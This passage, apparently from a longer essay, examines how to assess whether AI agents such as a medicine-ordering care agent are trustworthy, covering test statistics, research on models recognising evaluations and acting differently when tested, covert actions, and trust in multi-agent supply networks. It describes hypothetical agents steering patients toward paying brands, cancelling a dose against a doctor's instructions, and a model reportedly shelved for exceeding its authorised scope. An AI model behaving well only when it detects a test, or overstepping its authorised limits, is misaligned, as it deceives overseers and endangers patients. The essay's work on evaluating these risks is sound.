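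The ratio is better treated as evidence of trustworthiness than as trustworthiness itself. Otherwise, an agent would become less trustworthy every time a flooded road delayed a van, and a new agent could not be trustworthy at all. Taddeo describes a high ratio as a guarantee of future good behaviour. Ferrario and colleagues find this implausible, because a truster usually has only some degree of confidence that the trustee will do well enough for reliance to be worthwhile.

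### How much a clean record supports

An agent that succeeds in 97 of 100 trials may not succeed 97 per cent of the time in the long run. An agent with a long-run success rate of 95 per cent would score 97 or more in about a quarter of 100-trial tests, so the pharmacy's agent could easily mistake it for a better one.

A record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ruling out a low failure rate takes many trials. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, under which n trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that an agent fails less than 1 per cent of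 the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that use resembles the test, and that the agent stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable for Ruth's dispenser, but they can fail. If a gear swells in damp weather, failures will cluster on wet days, and 3,000 releases in a dry workshop would be little evidence of how the dispenser will perform in a wet autumn. But the device is simple enough that the manufacturer can list the conditions that matter, including humidity, temperature and wear, and run trials under each. The dispenser also won't start doing something new between testing and use.

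None of the three assumptions holds for the care agent. Suppose its makers test it on ten prescriptions, repeating each one 30 times for a total of 300 orders. If the agent always handles the same prescription the same way, they have run ten trials rather than 300. From ten trials without a failure, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, which is slightly lower than 3/n because n is so small.

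It is also unclear which cases the test should resemble. Buijsman (2024), in *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?*, raises this question about machine-learning algorithms in general. Ruth's doctor could look at the agent's record on all orders, on orders for heart patients, or on orders for heart patients who are travelling. A single overall success rate doesn't show that there is a choice to make. A record from a narrower group is more relevant to Ruth's next trip but contains fewer trials.

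The care agent can also change between the test and its use if it rewrites its own rules or its makers replace the underlying model. Ferrario notes that the spread of medical AI has already led regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to consider when a changed system is still the same one. In the paper on incremental trust, Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a program that learns can't be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless someone sufficiently controls the learning. That seems too strong, because an agent that learns from its mistakes may become more likely to do what it should. The claim is more plausible if it is about evidence, since each change makes the agent's old results a weaker guide to how it will behave.

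Success rates also depend on how long a task is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A model that fails half the time is no use for ordering medicines, so the horizon for 80 per cent success, which is always shorter, is more relevant to Ruth. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks (odds of 1:1) and at 80 per cent of tasks a fifth as long (odds of 4:1). If the odds keep quadrupling each time the task becomes five times shorter, the agent would succeed at 94 per cent of 38-minute tasks and 98.5 per cent of eight-minute ones. Even at eight-minute tasks, it would be less reliable than a good dispenser is at releasing a pill. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above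 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

### Why passing tests may prove little

More trials can make up for a small sample, but they can't help if a bad agent would have passed them too. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Call an agent "sound" if it would behave properly in use, and suppose that a sound agent passes every test. An agent that would misbehave in use passes each test with probability q. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them with probability qⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. After n passes, therefore:

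odds that the agent is sound = odds before testing × 1/qⁿ

The value of a long series of passes depends heavily on q:

| q | Factor after 100 passes | Passes needed to multiply the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 38,000 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

If Ruth's doctor begins with even odds and q is 0.99, a hundred passes raise the probability that the agent is sound from 50 to about 73 per cent. If q is 1, the passes leave it at 50 per cent. The rule of three does not account for this, because it applies only to the failure rate in conditions like those of the test.

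An agent can have a high q without any ability to deceive. Suppose the care agent steers patients towards brands that pay its maker a commission, but the test prescriptions include only unbranded drugs. The agent has no opportunity to misbehave, so it passes every time. Testers can fix this by giving it one, for instance by offering a brand that pays a high commission but is worse for the patient. This works only if the agent treats the test offer as it would a real one.

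### Whether models recognise tests

Some language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 records of interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

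These scores show what models can do when asked, and the question itself may prompt them to look for signs of a test. The researchers also chose the questions that best brought out each model's ability. The models responded partly to style, since all of them rated records of real use as less test-like when Claude models had written the replies. In a separate comparison of six models, the choice of model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

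Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. An assessor who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

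Recognising a test matters for the argument about q only if it affects behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In September 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported experiments on covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in these experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took such actions. The paper also cites later work on openly available reasoning models, in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers. The effect may therefore depend on the model and the kind of misbehaviour.

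An agent that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test would soon be caught, even if it recognises most tests. Suppose the care agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and takes the commission in the rest. Then q is 0.9, and the agent is almost certain to fail at least one of a hundred independent tests. But q would be much higher for an agent that takes the commission only when it is nearly sure that the patient is real. Tests written by one team also tend to be alike, so an agent that recognises one may recognise them all, and a hundred passes would then be little better evidence than one.

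A failed test can be far more informative than a passed one. If sound agents never fail, a single failure shows that an agent is unsound, however close q is to 1. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The care agent showed the same kind of fault when it cancelled a tablet against the doctor's instructions. Passing other tests would not make up for such a fault.

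Real failures are harder to interpret than this simple model suggests. Li and colleagues point out that an AI model may also behave badly because it has recognised that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. Such a model might behave better with real patients. But a maker who relies on this explanation needs separate evidence for it, since the same excuse could be offered for any failed test.

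### Looking inside the model

Evidence that an agent is trustworthy can come from studying a model's internal workings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six openly available models this way. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the two lists across the pairs to get a direction, then measured how far the list for any new prompt pointed that way.

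They then tried this measure on 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from an honesty test. It separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer of every model. But when another language model read 3,000 of each model's replies to prompts from the honesty test, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of them. The internal measure hardly predicted which prompts would produce such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

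The direction also affected what some of the models wrote. When the researchers pushed these models towards its test side during writing, the models said more about being tested. The average score for such remarks rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

An AUROC of 0.7 is too low to tell from a single prompt whether a model takes it to be a test. Prompts from an honesty test also differ from ordinary conversation in subject and style, so the measure may partly detect those differences. But the method could help with a series of tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such directions changed safety-relevant behaviour. An assessor could therefore repeat the care agent's tests with the direction suppressed. If the agent still refused the commission, its passes would be stronger evidence, because an agent that had refused only when it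 recognised a test would now be more likely to fail, which means a lower q in the formula.

Strong interventions can damage a model's performance, so a bad result might come from the damage. Heidari and colleagues, for example, found that one model sometimes returned empty replies. The assessor might also get a good result only because they suppressed the wrong direction.

### Knowing how the agent was trained

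Knowing how an agent was trained can change the odds that it is sound before any test. Suppose Ruth's doctor would ordinarily put the odds that such an agent is sound at 9:1, but lowers them to 1:9 on learning that its makers rewarded it during training for selling certain brands. With q at 0.99, a hundred passes raise the probability that the agent is sound to about 96 per cent on the first odds, but only 23 per cent on the second. So the same test results could justify releasing one agent and holding back another.

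A developer's records can also show when a trait appeared. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues could examine several stages of two Olmo models because the developers had published them. At the first stage, the models already distinguished tests from conversation to some extent. The distinction became much clearer once the developers trained the models on examples of good answers, and it changed little after that. Developers can use such results to decide which stage to examine, and assessors can see that a pass at a later stage may reflect what the model has learned about tests.

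### Outside audits and checkable records

Ruth can't inspect a model or its training, and the firm that can has an interest in selling the agent. An outside auditor could inspect both for her. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, points out that users can't run thousands of attempts to break into a system or examine its training data for unfairness, but they can use certificates and labels that summarize auditors' findings.

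An auditor's approval is evidence that an agent is trustworthy only if the auditor would have withheld it from a worse system. If auditors approve 90% of trustworthy agents and 90% of untrustworthy ones, their approval doesn't change the probability that an agent is trustworthy. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on whether a leading model would behave as intended, because the model had talked about being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. That refusal is a reason to take the evaluator's future verdicts more seriously.

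Auditors can also examine an agent's decisions after its release if the agent keeps useful records. Approval by a human supervisor is not enough. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. An agent can therefore gain approval by giving a plausible explanation, even for a bad decision. Lumbroso proposes that the record should include, for every important decision, what would have led to a different one.

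Ruth's care agent might record that it moved her evening dose by an hour because her train arrives at nine, and that it would have left the dose alone if she had been at home. An auditor can rerun the case without the train journey. If the agent still moves the dose, the stated reason did not make the difference. Lumbroso therefore scores a record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent will do in a changed case. He does not claim that this reveals what the agent computed, and he supports the proposal mainly with illustrative examples from his own projects. It still provides a practical test of whether the agent's account of a decision fits how it decides, which answerability requires.

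### When it is reasonable to stop checking

At some point Ruth has to decide whether to rely on the agent without further checks. Ferrario and colleagues build their incremental model of trust around that decision. By "control" they mean gathering or processing further information about whether a trustee is reliable. Their model has three kinds of trust:

- X has simple trust in Y if X is willing to rely on Y for some goal and plans to do so without control.
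- X has reflective trust in Y if X believes that Y is trustworthy.
- X has paradigmatic trust in Y if both are true.

Y is trustworthy for X if Y has properties that are objective reasons for X to rely on Y without control. Simple trust is close to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, and it can occur without any belief about the trustee. If Ruth leaves her orders to the care agent because she is too tired to think about them, she has only simple trust in it. Evidence can convince someone that an agent is trustworthy without making them willing to stop checking it. Ruth's doctor, for example, could read a thorough audit and conclude that the agent is trustworthy, but still check every order because the agent makes him uneasy.

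In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue that an explanation contributes to trust when it helps justify monitoring a system less. Simply making a user feel comfortable is not enough.

On this account, what makes someone trustworthy depends partly on the truster's situation. A heavily indebted family may have good reason to leave a child with an unknown babysitter if it has no alternative. Ferrario and colleagues call this babysitter relatively trustworthy, whereas one who is good enough for any family is absolutely trustworthy. They add that relative trustworthiness is not a sensible moral goal for AI, and that it is often better to give people more alternatives.

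It is misleading to call an agent "relatively trustworthy" because someone's circumstances give them good reason to rely on it without control. Baier's customers keep buying from the shop where someone poisoned the food because they have nowhere else to go. If they also can't check the food, they may have good reason to rely on the shop without control, but this doesn't make the shop trustworthy in any sense. Similarly, the lack of another pharmacy within reach of Ruth's home isn't evidence of anything good about her care agent. Audits and tests can provide evidence about the agent itself, which is the subject of the absolute notion of trustworthiness.

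In the 2024 paper, Ferrario asks when someone's credence in a system's trustworthiness, meaning their degree of confidence between 0 and 1, is justified. He gives a reliabilist answer, that the credence is justified if and only if it results from a reliable process of assessment, one that tends to produce credences close to the objective probability that the system is trustworthy. Ruth's confidence could therefore be justified by a label she doesn't understand, if people who go by such labels usually end up with about the right degree of confidence.

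Under Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, whether people are justified in believing an algorithm's results depends on how often the algorithm produces true beliefs. Ferrario instead looks at how well people judge the system. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that computational reliabilism is a good starting point but unsatisfactory.

In Ferrario's account, the objective probability that a system meets a fixed standard comes from imagining many copies of the system and testing each one. If 950 of 1,000 dispensers still meet the standard after two years, the probability that a given dispenser does is about 0.95. Suppose three nurses have credences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60 that the dispenser on their ward meets the standard. If Ferrario allows an error of 0.05, only the first two credences are close enough to the objective probability.

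He also offers a numerical measure of how reliable the process is. One version scores each credence as 1 minus its distance from the objective probability, then divides the average score by 1 plus the permitted error. The nurses score 0.95, 1 and 0.65, which average about 0.87, and dividing by 1.05 gives about 0.83. This measure is less clear than the definition. Its result differs from the share of nurses who were close enough, which is two thirds, and raising the permitted error lowers the score, although it never reduces the number of credences that count as close enough.

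The idea of many copies suits the care agent less well than it suits dispensers, which wear out one by one. If an update makes the agent start following commissions, every copy will probably fall below the standard at the same time. The objective probability is then close to either 0 or 1, and Ruth's cautious credence of 0.8 will be wrong in both cases, even if it was sensible given what she knew.

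To find out whether an assessment process is reliable, we also need to know which systems are actually trustworthy. Ferrario suggests experiments in which people assess simulated systems that stay stable, degrade slowly or degrade quickly, so that the experimenter already knows how trustworthy each one is. To be useful for the care agent, such an experiment should also include a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Assessors who consider only whether a system passes its tests would be as confident in that system as in a trustworthy one. If they had issued the label on Ruth's care agent, her confidence in the agent would not be justified, even if it happened to be trustworthy.

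## Trustworthiness in systems of many agents

A label on Ruth's care agent covers only one of the agents she depends on. Her tablets also come through a supply network in which the pharmacy, the wholesaler and the courier each run their own agent. The week the tablets she was counting on came four days late, an auditor could have examined each of these agents and found that it did exactly what its firm had set it to do. Anyone judging whether the delivery was trustworthy must first say who or what the trustee is.

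### Trusting an airline but no one in it

*Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes a passage from Walker's *Moral Repair* in which default trust rests on knowing "what to expect and from whom to expect it". People who deal with a large institution often know only what to expect, and Walker's idea of diffuse default trust applies to these cases.

*A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* explains the idea with the example of an airline with dismal service. A passenger may resent the company without resenting the pilot, the clerk at the desk or even some unknown employee who must have made a mistake. She expected good service from the airline and held it responsible for providing it. Her trust has spread from the people in a familiar setting to the organisation that makes it possible.

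If an airline cancels a flight and has one clerk to rebook two hundred people, a passenger can fairly resent the airline without having any particular person in mind, though it would be unfair to resent the clerk. The airline sold the tickets, drew up the timetable and decided how many clerks to employ. It can also read a complaint and hire more staff.

Buechner and Tavani apply the idea to online payments. A customer can hold the bank responsible for completing her payment without knowing which programs handle it, much as the passenger holds the airline responsible for good service. If the payment is lost, she complains to the bank, and the bank has to find out which program lost it.

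The comparison works because there is a bank, but Ruth's supply network has no equivalent. Three separately owned firms run the agents, and none of them offered her "the network" as a service. She can be as angry about her tablets as the passenger is about the flight, but the target of her anger is less clear.

### How far trust reaches

Carr agrees that people can trust organisations, because a company or a government agency is organised to act as a single agent. Someone whose airline loses her luggage can reasonably feel offended. But he says that some of the systems people live and work in are not agents. His example is Sally, an astronaut on the International Space Station. Her water depends on machines and people that depend on further machines and people, some of whom may have retired or died. She seems to trust this system in some sense, and Carr asks how she can if it is not an agent.

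Carr rejects two simple answers. One is that Sally trusts each person and machine separately, which she couldn't do because there are far too many and she has never heard of most of them. The other is that she trusts the station as a whole. Carr objects that the station is a place where agents live, not an agent itself. Trust in the whole also wouldn't explain why she trusts some parts and not others, such as her electric toothbrush.

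In Carr's view, Sally's trust follows chains of dependence. She directly trusts some people and machines because she communicates with them or because they take part in a shared practice. If one of them can provide her water only because a remote agent does its part, she trusts that agent too, but only with regard to the water. Trust alone doesn't carry along a chain in this way, since Ruth may trust her doctor, and the doctor may trust an accountant, without Ruth trusting the accountant. But if the water depends on the pump and the pump depends on the solar panels, then the water depends on the solar panels. Sally's trust doesn't extend to the toothbrush because the water doesn't depend on it.

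On this account, Ruth trusts the wholesaler's agent and the courier's agent without knowing that they exist, because she trusts the pharmacy to get her tablets to her by Thursday and the pharmacy can't do so without them. Buechner makes a similar claim about the agents a trustee relies on. He says they are not directly part of the trust relation, but the truster must trust them too if the trustee is to succeed.

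But Carr's principle extends trust too far. Suppose Ruth reads that the courier often loses parcels, and comes to distrust it. She may still trust the pharmacy, because she knows that it tracks every parcel and follows up on late ones. Her tablets still depend on the courier, so the principle wrongly implies that she trusts the courier too. The principle also fits poorly with Carr's own definition, on which trust involves a belief that the trustee is trustworthy enough, because Ruth has no beliefs about a wholesaler she has never heard of, even if her tablets depend on it.

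The chains show whom Ruth relies on better than they show whom she trusts. They are still useful to an assessor because they show which agents could stop the tablets from arriving.

### Compensation, prevention and cooperation

In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante (2010) considers how anyone could reasonably depend on a network they can't fully inspect. He distinguishes three ways of getting a result through someone else's behaviour, using the example of a music producer and a band. If the producer mainly wants a certain number of concerts, she can sign a contract that pays her if the band cancels. If she wants a concert to go ahead even when the band is unfit to play, she can use a recording. But if she and the band want to show that they are great live performers, neither will help. She has to trust the musicians to play well, and they have to trust each other.

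The same choices arise in the supply network. A refund is adequate compensation for late vitamins, but it is little use to someone who has missed a week of heart pills. A spare week's supply in Ruth's cupboard would prevent most of the harm. Trust is needed for the risks that remain, such as the wholesaler's agent failing to warn the pharmacy about a shortage that no contract mentions.

Durante thinks that trust always involves something the truster can't estimate. She may be able to rate an agent's competence from 0 to 1, but she must either trust it or not, and trusting it exposes her to whatever her estimate left out. Because this follows from the limits of her information, it holds whether the other agent is a person or a program. Durante concludes that trust between people and artificial agents is possible, provided that others can trace how the artificial agents reach their decisions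 and learn of their failures.

Durante responds to the objection that machines can't repent of a betrayal or fear being punished for one. He argues that repentance amounts to a public admission of failure, and that a trusted third party can produce the same effect by recording the failure and telling everyone. He treats a sanction as a loss of some kind, which a network can impose by lowering the agent's success rate until nobody lets it act.

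These measures would protect the other members of a network, but they don't replace what the sceptic says is missing, just as a speed camera can record an offence for the police without the driver confessing to it. Durante also argues that distributing trust over many agents turns an individual risk into a collective one. That is true of the financial risk, since the three firms could share the cost of Ruth's refund, but not of the risk to her health from missed doses.

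### Agents with better offers

A bad rating can warn others about an agent, and it could also give the agent a reason to behave better. In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (2002), Grosz, Kraus and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation called SPIRE. Buechner and Tavani later drew on these experiments when they applied diffuse default trust to artificial agents.

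In most of the experiments, a team of 60 agents worked together for 52 simulated weeks. Each week had 40 time slots with 50 tasks in each, and each task paid the agent that did it between 5 and 100 units of income. Randomly chosen agents also received outside offers, worth between 100 and 195 units, that clashed with their assigned tasks. To accept an offer, an agent had to default on its task. If a teammate was free, it did the task and earned the income. Otherwise nobody did the task. The members shared the cost of each default equally, and the cost was higher if nobody replaced the agent.

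Grosz and colleagues compared two social norms for discouraging defaults. Under the ranking norm, each agent starts with a score of 0, which changes every week:

s(w+1) = 0.5·s(w) − d − 5D

Here s(w) is the score at the start of week w, d is the number of times the agent defaulted that week and a teammate replaced it, and D is the number of times it defaulted and nobody could. Halving the old score each week makes past defaults count for less over time. The agent with the highest score gets the ten most valuable tasks it can do in the following week, the next agent gets the next ten, and so on. A central scheduler then assigns the remaining tasks at random.

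Two invented agents show how the rule works:

| Week | Agent A's defaults | A's new score | Agent B's defaults | B's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 with a replacement | −2 | 1 with a replacement | −1 |
| 2 | 1 without a replacement | −6 | 1 with a replacement | −1.5 |
| 3 | none | −3 | 1 with a replacement | −1.75 |
| 4 | none | −1.5 | 1 with a replacement | −1.875 |

After four weeks, agent A ranks above agent B, although A once left a task undone and B never did. Two weeks without another failure made up for A's lapse.

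Under the discount norm, the scheduler assigns every task at random, but each agent gets less than full pay for ten of its tasks each week. The reduction depends mostly on the agent's own record and slightly on the team's. Scores fade as they do under the ranking norm, but here a higher score is worse. Leaving the team's record aside, an agent with a score of 2 receives about 92 per cent of the value of those ten tasks, an agent with a score of 5 receives 52 per cent, and an agent with a score of 8 receives 12 per cent. Agents can predict these losses fairly well, whereas under the ranking norm their future income depends on how often everyone else defaults.

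An agent in SPIRE weighs the income it would get now against the income it expects to lose later. It may also take into account its "brownie points", a measure of how good a team member it has been that no other agent can see. It loses points when it defaults and gains some when it turns an offer down.

### Small gains for free riders

Agents defaulted less under the discount norm, and their teams earned more from team tasks. Individual agents tended to have somewhat higher incomes under the ranking norm, partly because nobody docked their pay. The difference in defaults became clearer as agents received more outside offers. When these rose from 10 to 75 per cent of the number of tasks, the share of offers for which no replacement was available rose from almost nothing to 48 per cent under the ranking norm, but only to 6 per cent under the discount norm.

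Grosz and colleagues also tested teams that mixed different kinds of agents. Under the ranking norm, agents that ignored brownie points earned slightly more than teammates that gave them some weight, and the difference was statistically significant. But a team made up entirely of agents that ignored brownie points earned less per member than a team of agents that gave them weight, and everyone's income rose as the share of agents that gave them weight grew. The same thing happened under both norms when some agents gave less weight to their future income than others. The less responsible agents were free riding on their teammates' restraint.

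The way the team shares its costs explains most of this. Suppose an agent receives an offer worth 80 more than its task, and defaulting on the task costs the team 120. In a team of 60, the agent pays 2 of the 120 and its teammates pay the other 118, so the agent comes out 78 ahead, before counting any damage to its score.

Grosz and colleagues expected free riding to disappear when outside offers were less common, but it didn't. They conclude that designers would still have little incentive to build less responsible agents, because such agents gain so little and the team loses so much. This is reassuring only if the designers care about the team. If competing firms supply the agents, most of the loss falls on other firms. A wholesaler that handles thousands of orders a day may then find even a small gain per order worthwhile.

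### What the scores measure

A good score might show that an agent is trustworthy, or only that defaulting has not yet been in its interest. *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation* (Das, Grosz and Pfeffer, 2002) helps separate these possibilities by simplifying the simulation enough to derive when an agent that weighs present against future income will default.

In their version, a default lowers an agent's reputation by 1 − γ, where γ is the share of its old reputation that carries over from one period to the next. Each point of reputation is worth β in income per period, and the agent gives all future periods together a weight of δ/(1 − δ), where δ is higher the more it cares about the future. It therefore defaults whenever

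value of the offer − value of the task > β(1 − γ)δ/(1 − δ)

If β is 20, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the right-hand side is 20 × 0.5 × 4 = 40. The agent keeps its commitment when an offer is worth 39 more than the task and breaks it when the offer is worth 41 more. The team's reputation affects everyone's pay, but it doesn't affect this decision because the agent assumes that the reputation will be the same either way. The decision also doesn't depend on who is counting on the task.

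Whether such an agent can be trustworthy depends on the account of trustworthiness. Walker allows that a trustworthy person may do as they should from fear of penalties. On Simion and Kelp's account, an agent could be fairly trustworthy if doing its tasks was part of its function and offers above its cutoff were rare. Jones would disagree, because on her account the agent must treat someone's counting on it as a reason. All three could agree that the agent's good conduct depends heavily on the scoring. If its reputation stopped affecting its pay, β would be 0 and the agent would default for any better offer.

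A score is therefore evidence of past conduct, like Taddeo's success ratio, and also an incentive to behave well. But the better the incentive works, the less the score shows about how an agent would behave without it. An assessor could test this by telling the agent that a particular default won't affect its score, or by offering it an unusually large gain for defaulting.

Brownie points are only another quantity in the agent's sum, though they are more like a conscience in that the agent gives them weight even though nobody else can see them. They depend on the values of the task and the offer, not on what happens to anyone who needed the task done. An agent that gives them too much weight will turn down offers it ought to accept.

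A trustworthy agent would sometimes choose to default on a commitment. Grosz and colleagues describe an agent that commits to a routine file backup, then breaks the commitment to help restore another system after a crash. A good colleague would do the same, preferably after telling the team. The scoring rule counts this default the same as one made for private gain. The wholesaler's agent might have had an equally good reason to fill the hospital's order before Ruth's, but a record of late deliveries would not include that reason.

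### Whether reliability adds up

Ruth's tablets might often be late even if every agent in the supply network had an excellent record. Suppose a delivery takes twenty steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and steps fail independently. The probability that all twenty succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so if a single failure delays the tablets, almost one delivery in five will be late. For 99 per cent of deliveries to arrive on time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

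Checks can make up for much of this. If each agent corrects nine in ten of the errors made in the previous step, and a final check catches a similar share of errors in the last step, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected error. About 98 per cent of deliveries then arrive on time.

Extra checkers help less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check each of Ruth's prescriptions for dangerous errors, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.1 per cent of errors get past all three. But if they are copies of one program and all miss the same errors, 10 per cent get past all three, the same as with a single checker.

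Even a small weakness shared by all the checkers can account for most of the errors that they all miss. Suppose three checkers all miss the same 2 per cent of errors, perhaps because none of them has information about a new drug, and otherwise fail independently. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, but about 2 per cent of errors get past all three, which is twenty times as many as if all their failures were independent. An assessor can detect this only by giving all three the same errors and counting how often they fail together.

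A network can also be more reliable than its members. If two wholesalers each fill 90 per cent of orders on time, a pharmacy that uses both can get 99 per cent of its orders filled on time, as long as the wholesalers' shortages are independent. They won't be if both buy from the same factory. Reliability also depends on spare capacity. In SPIRE, when the agents had enough work to occupy two thirds of them at a time, a replacement was always available for an agent that received an outside offer. When the work occupied five sixths of them, no replacement was available for about 5 per cent of offers, and when it occupied them all, none was ever available. So the same default could do a team little harm or a lot, depending on how busy the other agents were.

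Adding up the agents' success rates can't reveal a failure of the whole system when each agent meets its own standard, as happened in the week when Ruth's tablets were late. The wholesaler's agent had good reason to serve a hospital first, and the courier's agent had good reason to wait until the van was full. But none of the agents' standards included getting Ruth her tablets by Thursday.

Agents in a group can also behave in ways that a test of a single agent would not reveal. In games that Shi and colleagues ran with language models, a player could often gain only by making the group worse off, a temptation that an agent working alone never faces. An agent's good behavior when working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a group.

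Assessors therefore need to test the network as a whole, including in weeks with a public holiday or a shortage. They also need a standard for it, such as the share of patients who run out of tablets. Somebody has to choose that standard and be able to act when the network falls short of it.

### Who answers for the late tablets

If the artificial agents keep good records, Ruth could demand an explanation from them. The wholesaler's agent could report that the hospital's order had priority, and the courier's agent could say that half-empty vans cost too much. Both explanations would be true, but neither would explain why nobody made sure she had her tablets in time. Suppose each agent caused two of the four days' delay, and the pharmacy had enough stock to cover either two-day delay but not both. Then neither agent had reason to think its own decision would leave her without medicine.

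Ruth could also blame the network as a whole. The network isn't an agent, but people sometimes properly resent a group that isn't one. If six neighbours hear Ruth fall and each assumes that another has called an ambulance, she can resent all six, although they have never formed an organisation. But each neighbour could easily have called and should have, whereas the agents in the network didn't pass up any such chance. The network also can't read her complaint or change how it works, as an airline can.

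That leaves the firms. The pharmacy accepted Ruth's order, so it owes her the tablets on time even if the courier was slow. It can then complain to the wholesaler and the courier under its contracts with them. In this way, answerability can follow the chains of dependence that Carr describes, with each firm answering to the one that relies on it. Ruth needs to know only the pharmacy. This works less well if the pharmacy is small and has only one wholesaler to choose from, because it can then apologise to her but can't get anything changed. In that case a regulator, or a body that the firms set up together, would need power over the whole chain.

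An investigator needs to know where the delay occurred. Durante describes a method for tracing software agents that move from one computer to another. Each computer that receives an agent checks the move with the computer it came from, so that no single computer can remove the latest part of the agent's trail. The wholesaler and the courier could similarly both record when a parcel changes hands, so that neither could pass off its own delay as the other's. This trail would show who had the tablets on Tuesday, but not who should have noticed that Ruth was about to run out.

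One objection to diffuse trust is that it hides the people responsible. A passenger who resents "the airline" may never ask who decided to employ so few clerks, and the executive who made the decision may be happy with that. Each firm in a network can blame "the system", and this sounds more plausible the more firms there are.

This is a good reason to go beyond diffuse resentment, but it doesn't show that the resentment is misplaced. Ruth shouldn't have to work out which of several unknown firms delayed her tablets before she is entitled to complain. If she had to, the firms with the most tangled arrangements would be the safest from complaints. Her complaint should oblige someone with access to the records to find out what happened.

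The inquiry may find that nobody was at fault the first time, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen how the two delays would combine. But once the firms know about the problem, they can keep more stock or have one agent monitor the total delay. If they do neither and Ruth's tablets are late again for the same reason, the people who read the report and changed nothing are responsible.
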